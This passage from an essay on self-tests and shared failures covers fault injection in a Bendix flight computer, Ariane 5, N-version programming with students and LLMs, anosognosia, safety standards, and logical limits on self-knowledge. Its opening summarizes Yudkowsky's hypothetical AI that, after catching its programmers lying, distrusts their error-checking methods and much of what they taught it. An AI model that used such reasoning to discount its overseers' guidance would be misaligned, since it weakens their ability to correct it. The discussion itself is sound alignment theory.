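An engineer can measure the shared-failure share, *c*, only for the faults she tries. To judge the rest, she has to consider what could make the tester and the tested part fail together. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives an early example. An AI learns its goals partly from what its programmers tell it, and they also teach it methods for finding mistakes, including their own. It then finds that they were wrong about something. Yudkowsky argues that it should distrust the methods too only to the extent that the same cause is likely to have produced both the mistake and a flaw in the methods. A mistake on one question is little reason to think that the programmers misunderstood error-checking, so the AI can keep using their methods to look for other mistakes.

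A deliberate lie is different, because someone who lies about one thing has a motive to tamper with whatever would expose the lie. The AI should expect lies in the error-checking methods too, especially in the programmers' assurance that they can be trusted. A faint suspicion of lying may do little damage. But if the AI caught its programmers lying about something basic, and then lying again to cover it up, nearly everything they had taught it could become doubtful.

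Yudkowsky also describes a case between these two. The AI reads about human nature and decides there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that bias has made its programmers overstate their confidence in everything, including their confidence in their own confidence. Unless it finds other grounds for trusting them, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8 per cent sure of any of their claims. Repeating a self-test can raise confidence only up to a similar limit if some faults make the test pass every time.

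A failing power supply can cause a system that tests itself to report false results. How often this happens depends a great deal on the kind of fault.

### Faults injected into a flight computer

McGough and Swern (1981), in *Measurement of Fault Latency in a Digital Avionic Mini Processor*, came close to measuring *c* for permanent faults in a processor. Working at the Bendix Corporation under contract to NASA, they simulated the processor of an aircraft control computer as a circuit of about 5,100 logic gates, which let them insert a fault at any point. Each fault lasted throughout the test and either held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 or reversed one bit of the processor's internal instructions.

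The self-test, written for the study, consisted of 241 small tests and took three milliseconds on the real machine. Each test compared a result with a stored answer, and the program added 1 to a counter if they matched. At the end, the program copied the counter into memory, and only a final value of 241 counted as a pass.

McGough and Swern injected 300 randomly chosen faults inside the chips. They judged that 71 could not affect any computation, often because the faults lay in unused parts of the circuit. The self-test caught 198 of the other 229, or 86.5 per cent.

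In 103 of those 198 cases, the processor did not finish even the first small test, usually because the fault made it jump out of the program. So 45 per cent of the 229 faults disabled the tester almost at once. The test still gave a fail in these cases, because the counter held the wrong number. A processor has to do a lot of correct work to reach 241, and one that has run out of control is unlikely to get there by chance. *c* would be very high here if it counted every fault that disables the tester, including those that produce a fail.

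Bendix made an accidental pass even less likely in flight. The value that meant "pass" was not stored in memory, so the program had to compute it, and separate circuits decoded the answer. If the value did not arrive in time, those circuits disconnected the computer, provided that its partner had passed. This is much safer than signalling success with a zero, as Carneiro's proof checker does.

Only the 31 faults that the test missed matter for *c*. McGough and Swern examined each of them. Seven were in registers that the test had not tried with enough different numbers, and eight were in the memory that holds the processor's internal instructions. Three affected a type of jump that the test never used. In two cases the processor read from the wrong register, but the right and wrong registers held the same number throughout the test. In all these cases the tester worked, but the test didn't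 cover the conditions that would have revealed the fault.

For four of the 31, the study names the affected circuit but gives no reason for the miss. If all four had forced a pass, *c* would be 4/229, or about 1.7 per cent. If none had, the best estimate would be zero, with a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 1.3 per cent.

This figure is very low, but the experiment left out some of the most likely routes to a false pass. The simulated memory that held the test program and its stored answers never failed, and the final check of the counter took place outside the simulated processor. The experiment simulated only one fault at a time and did not model the power supply or heat. McGough and Swern recommended that later work find the proportion of faults that prevent a processor from detecting its own failure. In *A method of measuring fault latency in a digital flight control system*, McGough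 later analysed about 2,500 hardware faults applied at a NASA facility, but the assessment again started from a single-fault model.

The study also shows that injecting faults only at a chip's pins can lead an engineer to overestimate coverage. McGough and Swern put another 200 faults on the pins, the usual place for tests on real hardware. The self-test caught 185 of the 189 that could have any effect, or 97.9 per cent. That met the designer's target of at least 95 per cent, which the test had missed when the faults were inside the chips. Pin faults are easier to catch because a pin carries signals for many operations, so a fault there soon causes errors, while a fault deep inside a chip may cause them only with certain numbers.

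More tests of the same kind would not have helped much. At most 46 of the 241 small tests caught an internal fault, because the designer wrote them to cover the processor's instructions, and many instructions use the same circuits. Running an ordinary program repeatedly was not very effective either. In another part of the study, a program that fetched and stored numbers gave a wrong result on its first number for 29.9 per cent of 1,000 internal faults. Seven more numbers raised this only to 38.3 per cent.

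Bendix wanted the self-test mainly to settle disagreements between computers. The aircraft carried three identical computers, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. If the remaining two later disagreed, they were in the same deadlock as two units that test each other in Preparata and colleagues' model. Each then ran its self-test, and one that failed was disconnected from the controls, but the deadlock remained if both passed.

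### Ariane 5 and identical backups

The three flight computers would not have protected against a mistake in their shared design. A mistake of this kind caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to break up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby, and both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit.

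Both units detected the error, which arose in a calculation that had no purpose after lift-off, and shut down as their designers intended. The standby unit shut down a fraction of a second before the active one, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

The official inquiry found that the designers had prepared for random hardware failures. If one unit breaks by chance, it makes sense to shut it down and use the other. But a number that makes one copy of a program fail will also make an identical copy fail, so the chance that the backup would fail with the active unit was close to 1. Both units reported an error, so the disaster was not a false pass. If the mistake had instead produced a wrong but plausible speed, a computer comparing the two units would have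 found that they agreed, and the result would have been a false pass.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws the same distinction. Hardware that wears out tends to fail independently, so duplicates can make a system much more reliable, but this isn't necessarily true of software.

### Programs written separately

One remedy is N-version programming, in which different teams each write a program to the same specification and the programs vote on the result. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the programs will rarely be wrong together.

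Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote, without consulting one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which then ran them all on a million inputs. Six programs never failed. On 1,255 inputs, two or more programs were wrong. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that re-examines the figures.

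Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that some of these critics had described the work inaccurately, and that it tested only the hypothesis that the versions fail independently. A common objection is that the programmers were students. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. But better programmers would make fewer mistakes of every kind, and the remaining mistakes could still coincide. People also often blame the shared specification, though Shape of Code reports no known published study that has tested this. Even if the specification is the cause, the result is just as relevant, because real projects also give every team the same specification.

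Programs can fail together without any shared misunderstanding, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the theory. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each programmer has a 10 per cent chance of getting a hard one wrong, and that nobody gets an easy one wrong. A typical program then fails on 0.1 per cent of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But on the hard inputs both fail one time in a hundred, which makes one in 10,000 overall. In general, if *θ* is the chance that a random programmer gets a given input wrong, two programs both fail with probability

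(average of *θ*)² + (variance of *θ*),

and the second term is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. The programmers in this example worked separately and had no misconception in common. Much the same could happen with a self-test, since the cases that a designer finds difficult are likely to trouble the person who writes the test too.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write code. Twenty-three language models from several companies wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On the million inputs, two or more of those 48 failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

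Writing the programs in three languages did little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs caused shared failures altogether, so at least 416 must have made two or more programs fail in each language. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

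Voting was still worthwhile. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and a voting group of three failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure.

The results of any experiment of this kind also depend on how it judges the answers. Ron and colleagues compared the answers with those of their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. Where the specification is ambiguous, programs counted as failing together may only have read it differently from the people who wrote the reference. If the reference contains the same mistake as all the other programs, the experiment won't count that mistake.

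Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the benefit of voting among programs with the benefit it would have if the programs failed independently. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 competition-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures, which implies that independence would have raised the share to roughly 95 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

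They also read the faulty code and found that two programs that failed on different tests often contained the same mistake. Counting shared failures can therefore miss a shared cause, since a different set of tests might have exposed the mistake in both programs at once.

### Losing an ability and the awareness of its loss

The brain both moves the body and keeps track of whether the body has moved. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people whose left arm is paralysed insist that they can move it. When asked to raise the arm, they may say they just did. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. It is a clear natural example of a false pass, because the same injury takes away an ability and leaves the person reporting that nothing is wrong.

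Many other people with the same paralysis know about it. Estimates of the share who are unaware range from under a tenth to over half, partly because doctors ask at different times after the stroke and in different ways. Awareness often returns within days or weeks, even when the paralysis remains. A patient may also recognise one loss, such as blindness on one side, but deny the paralysis. The brain therefore doesn't seem to rely on one general tester that either works or fails.

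Anna Berti and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2005 that denial of paralysis went with damage to areas that help to plan movements. They suggested that the brain may monitor movement using part of the same network that produces it. But a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplies, so an ability and the awareness of it might instead fail together just because they depend on the same artery.

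The patients who know about their paralysis show that the tester is at least partly separate from what it tests. They don't show that it is completely separate, because in some of them the stroke cut the pathway from the brain to the muscles and left the planning areas intact. If Berti and colleagues are right, damage to the planning areas is more likely to cause a false pass than damage further along the pathway. A single value of *c* for "paralysis" would then average over quite different injuries.

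### How safety standards allow for shared failures

Engineers who design a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system can't wait for enough accidents to measure how often its parts fail together. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, they instead estimate a common-cause fraction, *β*. This is the share of one channel's failures that will also affect a second channel doing the same job.

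Suppose each channel has a one in a thousand chance of failing between inspections, and *β* is 2 per cent. A shared cause will then disable both channels in about one in 50,000 inspection intervals, while two separate failures will do so in only about one in a million. Because nearly all the danger comes from shared causes, making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce it only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if the channels were independent.

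The standard has a checklist that gives points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The total score determines *β*, which ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronic logic and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. For two channels on a single chip, *β* starts at 33 per cent in the 2010 edition, and a design must bring it down to 25 or less to be acceptable. These figures come mostly from the judgement of experienced engineers, and a high score doesn't prove that a particular system has a low *β*.

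*β* also differs from *c*, because a shared cause may disable a tester without making it report a pass. In the Bendix experiment, at least 45 per cent of the faults disabled the tester, but few if any forced a pass. A designer can therefore reduce *c* in two ways, by keeping faults away from the tester or by ensuring that a broken tester reports a fail.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also limits faults that stay hidden in a safety mechanism until the part it protects fails too. At its strictest level, at most 10 per cent of faults may stay hidden, weighted by how often they occur and excluding those that are dangerous by themselves. The next level down allows 20 per cent.

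Regular testing makes it much less likely that the safety mechanism is broken at any given moment. Suppose that a monitoring circuit breaks once in 100,000 hours on average. If nobody tests it, there is about a one in ten chance that it will be broken after 10,000 hours of driving. If the car tests it thoroughly at the start of every one-hour journey, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about one in 200,000. But testing helps only when the circuit and the part it protects break at different times. A power surge that destroys both together leaves no time for a test between the two failures. The standard calls for a separate analysis of such shared causes, and sets no figure for them comparable to *β*.

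### What each kind of separation achieves

A designer can separate a tester from the part it tests by running the tester at a different time, putting it in a different place, or giving it a different design. The evidence suggests that each method works well against some faults and hardly at all against others.

| Kind of fault | Testing again later | Testing from separate hardware | Testing with a different design |
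|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Usually enough, unless the disturbance changed stored data | Helps if the disturbance is local | Adds little |
| Permanent | Adds little, because the test uses the same circuits | Very effective, unless the two share power or cooling | Helps if the new test uses other circuits |
| Design | No help | No help if the hardware and software are copies | Helps partly, because separate designers make some of the same mistakes |

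For transient faults, the interval between tests has to be longer than the disturbance. The bursts of errors on Google's quantum chip faded over several hundred cycles, so a second check one cycle later would have fallen within the same burst. The tester also has to be far enough away to be outside the disturbance. Radiation may flip one bit without affecting the next chip, while electromagnetic interference can disturb a whole cabinet.

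The Bendix experiment's low figure for permanent faults applies only to faults inside a processor, and not to faults that depend on heat, like some of the defects at Alibaba.

A self-test is weakest against design faults. Only a different design helps, and even then the gain is limited. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, but it would have removed more than 99 per cent if the failures had been independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model gained least from voting, so it also seems unwise to have one model write both a program and its test.

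### Which measurement would settle the matter

An engineer can use fault injection to find *c* for permanent and transient faults in her own system, and the Bendix study suggests how to make the result trustworthy. She should inject faults where they occur, even if the pins are easier to reach. She should include the memory that holds the self-model, the comparison circuit, and the power and timing signals that the tester shares with the rest of the system. Each kind of fault should be as common in her sample as it is in service, because a rare fault that always forces a pass may matter less than a common one that occasionally does.

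When a self-test misses a fault, the engineer has to find out why, as McGough and Swern did. If the test never used the faulty circuit, she can add a test that does. If the fault itself made the test report a pass, she has to move part of the tester to other hardware or make a pass harder to produce by accident.

The smaller she hopes to show that *c* is, the more faults she needs. If none of 300 representative faults forces a pass, she can be 95 per cent confident that *c* is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, she would need about 3,000 faults, which is feasible in a simulator.

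An engineer can't inject design faults she doesn't know about. The closest substitute is to have several groups write the program and its test separately, run them on many inputs, and count how often the test approves a wrong answer. Someone still has to know the right answers, and if everyone misreads the specification in the same way, the resulting errors won't be counted.

Even this is infeasible when the required reliability is extreme. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would have to watch it run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability. They also think the subjective arguments for independence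 are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

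## Limits on self-knowledge that would remain on perfect hardware

A computer whose parts never wore out and whose bits never flipped would have no transient or permanent faults. It could still have design faults, because perfect hardware would run a mistaken program exactly as written, so it would still have a reason to test itself. Several arguments from agent foundations, physics, logic and philosophy suggest that even this computer could never know itself completely.

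### A self-model as large as the machine

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a boy playing a video game with an agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. The boy can hold the whole game in his mind because he isn't part of it. A fully detailed model of the agent's world would have to include her, so the part describing her would have to be as big as she is. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

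Counting gives the same result for a computer's memory. If the memory has *n* bits and the self-model uses *k* of them, the model has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible contents and the memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. With eight bits of memory and a four-bit model, 16 possible models have to cover 256 states.

A machine can get around this by storing the same information twice. If the last four bits are always a copy of the first four, then four bits reading 1011 describe the entire memory, including themselves. But only 16 of the 256 states have this form, so the machine uses half its memory to hold the copy.

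A program's text is much easier to store than its running state. It may seem that no program could contain its own text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. Yet programmers write programs that print their own text, known as quines, for fun. The trick also works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

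Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole line again. The same words serve once as an instruction and once as text to copy, so the copy doesn't need to contain another copy. Von Neumann used this idea in his design for a self-copying machine, which follows its stored description to build the new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes the trick general. Let *f* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and an input. Then there is a program *e* that gives, for every input *x*,

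*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

The program *e* does whatever *f* would do with *e*'s own text. A program can therefore measure its own length, search its text for a known mistake, or simulate itself.

The theorem doesn't give a program access to its full running state. A program with a thousand bytes of text might use a gigabyte of memory. A copy of the text would take up a millionth of that space, but a separate record of the whole gigabyte would leave no room for anything else. The program could simulate itself from the beginning, but each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation would always lag behind and show only past states.

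The size argument rules out a complete self-model, but most self-tests don't need one because they compare only a few results with what the design should produce. The Cornell robot, for example, used a model of eight numbers to detect that one of its legs had been shortened.

For design faults, working out what a description implies is often harder than storing it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the world, yet infer their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has a fairly short description but 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. A proof can cover every pair at once, if someone can find one. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether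 it will eventually stop, but people can still prove that many particular programs do.

### Measuring a system from inside

A computer might try to measure its own state instead of storing a model of it. Breuer argues in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result applies in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

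Mayburov (2008) explains in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* that, in the classical case, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole system. Suppose the observer is a three-bit register inside a five-bit machine. Anything it learns has to appear in its three bits, which have eight possible states, but the machine has 32. Some different states of the machine must therefore leave the register in the same state, and the observer can't tell them apart. Mayburov disputes Breuer's further conclusion about quantum measurement, but not this one.

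Breuer's result still allows an observer to tell sound states from faulty ones. If 16 of the machine's states are sound and 16 are faulty, one bit can record which kind it is in. The observer still couldn't identify the exact state, but an engineer wouldn't need to know the exact state to decide whether to withdraw the machine.

Counting states leaves out how the observer gets its information. The observers in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) are groups of classical particles that learn about other objects by interacting with them. They can read only part of their own state, such as the positions of their particles. When one of these particles measures an object's position, the particle's unknown momentum interferes with the measurement. A second particle could measure that momentum, but its own unknown momentum would then disturb the first particle's position, so adding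 particles only moves the uncertainty from one to the next.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, asked whether this limit would disappear if the observer could read its own state completely. They found that the answer depends on how much the observer already knows about its measuring equipment, and on whether it is trying to learn about the object's past, its future or both. An observer with full access to its own state but only partial knowledge of the equipment's starting state can learn at most half of the object's variables. If measurements must also be repeatable, so that measuring again gives the same result, some limit remains even for an observer with full access to its own state.

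These results are about exact positions and momenta in a deliberately simple model. A digital circuit only has to distinguish voltages in the range for 0 from voltages in the range for 1, which usually requires no information about the momentum of any particle.

### A device that predicts its own answer

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives a limit that doesn't depend on the laws of physics. Let *u* be a complete possible history of the universe. Wolpert describes an inference device by two functions of *u*. The setup *X*(*u*) covers how someone has configured the device and what question they have put to it. The conclusion *Y*(*u*) is the device's answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity *Γ* if, for every value *γ* that *Γ* can take, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with that setup,

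*Y*(*u*) = 1 if *Γ*(*u*) = *γ*, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise.

So for each question of the form "Is *Γ* equal to *γ*?", somebody must be able to set up the device so that its answer is certain to be right.

Under this definition, no device can infer its own conclusion. It would need a setup that guaranteed the right answer to "Is your answer no?" But if it answers yes, the right answer is no, and if it answers no, the right answer is yes. In symbols, *Y* would have to equal −*Y*, which is impossible when *Y* is 1 or −1.

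The question can also be about the outside world. Suppose a computer has to answer a question at noon about the state of the universe at one o'clock. Assume that the universe is classical and deterministic, and that different states at noon always lead to different states at one. All the possible noon states in which the computer's display shows "yes" lead to a particular group of states at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside that group at one o'clock. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be inside the group, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside. The answer is wrong either way, however long the computer has to work on it, and even if its program contains the correct answer.

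A later paper on inference devices, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), notes that such limits would apply even to agents that could compute more than any Turing machine or send signals faster than light.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which someone has to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road differently. One way to avoid this kind of problem is to replace a definite prediction with a probability. In a mathematical scheme called reflective oracles, agents can reason about one another because the oracle they consult answers at random wherever a definite answer would cause a contradiction. However, the scheme requires agents with unlimited processing power.

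Aerts argues in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The argument assumes that an observer that can test for a property can also test for its opposite, by swapping yes and no. Aerts requires a perfect observer to be right whatever the state of the thing it observes. This excludes an observer that always answers yes, such as a checker with its output wire stuck at "match", which might be right half the time without observing anything.

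A separate device B may be able to infer something about device A that A can't infer about itself. But Wolpert proves that the two can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose they could. Someone could then set up A to answer "Is B's answer yes?" and B to answer "Is A's answer no?" A's answer would have to match B's, while B's answer would have to be the opposite of A's, which is impossible.

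Wolpert writes that these limits are often irrelevant, because people seldom need a device that can answer every possible question. For any single quantity, some device infers it. An engineer wants to know whether a multiplier works, and the answer doesn't depend on what the tester reports. Two computers can test each other's multipliers without predicting each other's verdicts.

### Proving one's own soundness

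A perfect computer could try to prove that its reasoning was sound, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits what it can prove. The theorem applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic whose axioms a program can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove its own consistency.

This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □*P* means that the system can prove the statement *P*, then

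□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

In words, if the system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* is provable, then it can prove *P*. To get Gödel's result, let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Since *P* is false, "□*P* → *P*" means that the system can't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that it is consistent. If the system could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and it would be inconsistent.

Soundness is stronger than consistency because it means that everything the system proves is true. To certify its own soundness, the system would have to prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent system can therefore prove □*P* → *P* only for statements it can already prove.

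The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. It constructs a statement *L* that is equivalent to "if the system can prove *L*, then *P*". Suppose that the system has already proved □*P* → *P*. It can then reason as follows:

1. If *L* is provable, then "if *L* is provable, then *P*" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If *L* is provable, the system can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof.
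3. Together, these show that if *L* is provable, then *P* is provable. By the starting assumption, *P* is then true.
4. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true. This is equivalent to *L*, so the system has now proved *L*.
5. The system can therefore prove that *L* is provable, and *P* follows from step 4.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as a self-test, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so any such system that passed the test would be inconsistent.

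Gödel's theorem doesn't show that arithmetic is unsound, or that nobody can have good reason to trust it. The usual axioms of set theory prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, though anyone who relies on that proof has to trust set theory. Some weaker systems can prove their own consistency. The theorem also allows a proof that a program follows its rules, such as the one Carneiro plans for his proof checker. That proof would show that accepted theorems follow from the axioms, not that the axioms are consistent. A test of a multiplier needs many simple facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, which are also easy to prove.

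An agent that reasons about its own program can still go wrong because of Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It first searches for proofs about how much money it would get from each choice. If it searches long enough, it proves that it would get nothing for taking the ten, so it takes the five.

The proof contains no mistake. The agent doesn't take the ten, so any statement that begins "if the agent takes the ten" has a false premise, and in logic such statements count as true. The error is in the agent's design, so more time to think wouldn't correct it, and a self-test that compared the agent's behaviour with its program would correctly show a match.

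### What makes a result a malfunction

A self-test also needs a standard of correct behaviour. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the physical facts about a machine don't determine what that standard is. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, much as steps in a program are. He outlined the argument in a footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and expanded on it in lectures in 1984. Burgess explains the lectures in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016).

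He asked what makes a physical device multiply. It can't be that the device gives the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited and it will eventually break down. Burgess illustrates the problem with an operation he calls "nultiplication", which gives the product when the inputs are less than *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* exceeds the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. The two operations agree on every input anyone will ever try, so the device's record fits both equally well.

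Kripke's main point is that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to carry out. Even a complete physical description of what the machine does can't specify that program. Saying that the device would give the true product of even the largest numbers if it didn't malfunction therefore assumes that we already know what a malfunction is. If the device is meant to nultiply, giving the product of two enormous numbers would be the malfunction.

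Google's faulty processor, whose decryption undid its own encryption errors, is a more practical example. Its output was wrong only because Google wanted the standard method, AES. If someone had wanted data encrypted the way this processor did it, the processor would have been working correctly. Whether hardware counts as perfect also depends on what someone wants it to compute.

Kripke accepted that for an ordinary computer, the designers' intentions determine which of its outputs are mistakes. If a machine with no known designer fell from the sky, engineers could map every circuit in it and still not know which of its outputs were mistakes. Burgess thinks an evolved brain is in much the same position, since evolution has no intentions.

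Some philosophers have looked for the standard in the machine's dispositions, its tendencies to behave in certain ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* groups the objections to this view into three kinds. First, dispositions are finite, while a rule such as addition covers infinitely many cases. Second, people can be disposed to make systematic errors. Third, dispositions don't determine what someone ought to do, as a rule does. The second objection applies directly to Google's processor, which was disposed to get AES wrong every time.

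Supporters of the dispositional view reply that a disposition can be present even when something stops it from showing. Poison is still poisonous when somebody has taken the antidote. A calculator might likewise have a disposition to add correctly that a fault sometimes masks. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, object that at least some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person or machine itself. An antidote comes from outside the poison, but a badly designed circuit is as much a part of the calculator as a good one. It is then hard to say why the good circuit gives the calculator its true disposition while the bad one only masks it.

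A machine's tendency to correct its own mistakes does not supply an independent standard of correctness, because what a self-test counts as a mistake also depends on its own dispositions. If a robot refits its self-model to its damaged body, for example, it will later treat the intact body as the mistake.

A physical malfunction also needn't produce a wrong result. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker complains that philosophers have confused miscomputation with malfunction, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's claim that a malfunctioning computer miscomputes. The Bendix study gives the distinction some support, because many of its injected faults could not affect any computation.

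Kripke's argument shows that the standard for what counts as a fault has to come from somewhere other than the machine's physical behaviour. It doesn't make faults imaginary or hard to detect. The designers of a manufactured machine can usually write the standard down and store it in the machine, which can then use it without help. But the machine can't discover by self-examination alone that its designers wanted something different from what they stored.

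### How much a single bit can detect

A machine can detect many faults without knowing itself completely. The parity bit shows how little it may need to know. Take a word of *k* bits, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, and add one more bit,

*p* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) mod 2,

which is 0 if the word has an even number of 1s and 1 if it has an odd number. The total number of 1s, including *p*, is then always even. (Carter and Schneider's checker used the opposite convention and made the total odd, which works just as well.)

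The word 1011001 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0, and the machine stores 10110010. If any one of these eight bits flips, including the parity bit, the number of 1s rises or falls by one and becomes odd, which reveals the error. One parity bit can detect a single flip in a word of any length, even a million bits. But if two bits flip, the number of 1s is even again, and the check misses the error. In general, the check detects an error whenever the number of flipped bits is odd, and only then.

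The checker can also be tiny, since it needs only one bit of its own memory. That bit starts at 0 and reverses each time a 1 arrives, so if it is 0 at the end of the word, the number of 1s is even. The result doesn't show which bit of the word flipped or what the word contained, and the checker keeps no copy of the word.

The limits on complete self-knowledge don't prevent a parity checker from working. A one-bit record can't distinguish the 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> possible states of a stored *k*-bit word and its parity bit, but the checker only has to sort them into two groups. It doesn't have to predict its own result or prove that arithmetic is sound. The designers set the standard when they decided that an even total means a correct word.

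A parity bit doesn't help detect design faults, because a mistaken program stores its wrong answers with the correct parity. Detecting those faults requires a different standard, such as the worked examples published with AES, but that standard can also be very small compared with the machine.

Physical failures therefore hinder the detection of ordinary faults more than the limits on self-knowledge do. The parity checker's own circuits can fail, and its result is no more reliable than the last gate that produces it. The check also works well only if flips are rare and seldom come in pairs. Suppose each bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. For a 64-bit word with its parity bit, two flips are so much rarer than one that the check misses only about one corrupted word in 31 million. For a word of a million bits, it misses about one in 2,000.

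Shared causes can make a parity check much less reliable. If 1% of the radiation strikes that corrupt a 64-bit word flip two neighbouring bits, parity will miss about 1% of corrupted words. Memory designers can reduce this risk by assigning neighbouring cells to different words. A strike on two neighbouring cells then flips one bit in each of two words, and parity detects both errors.
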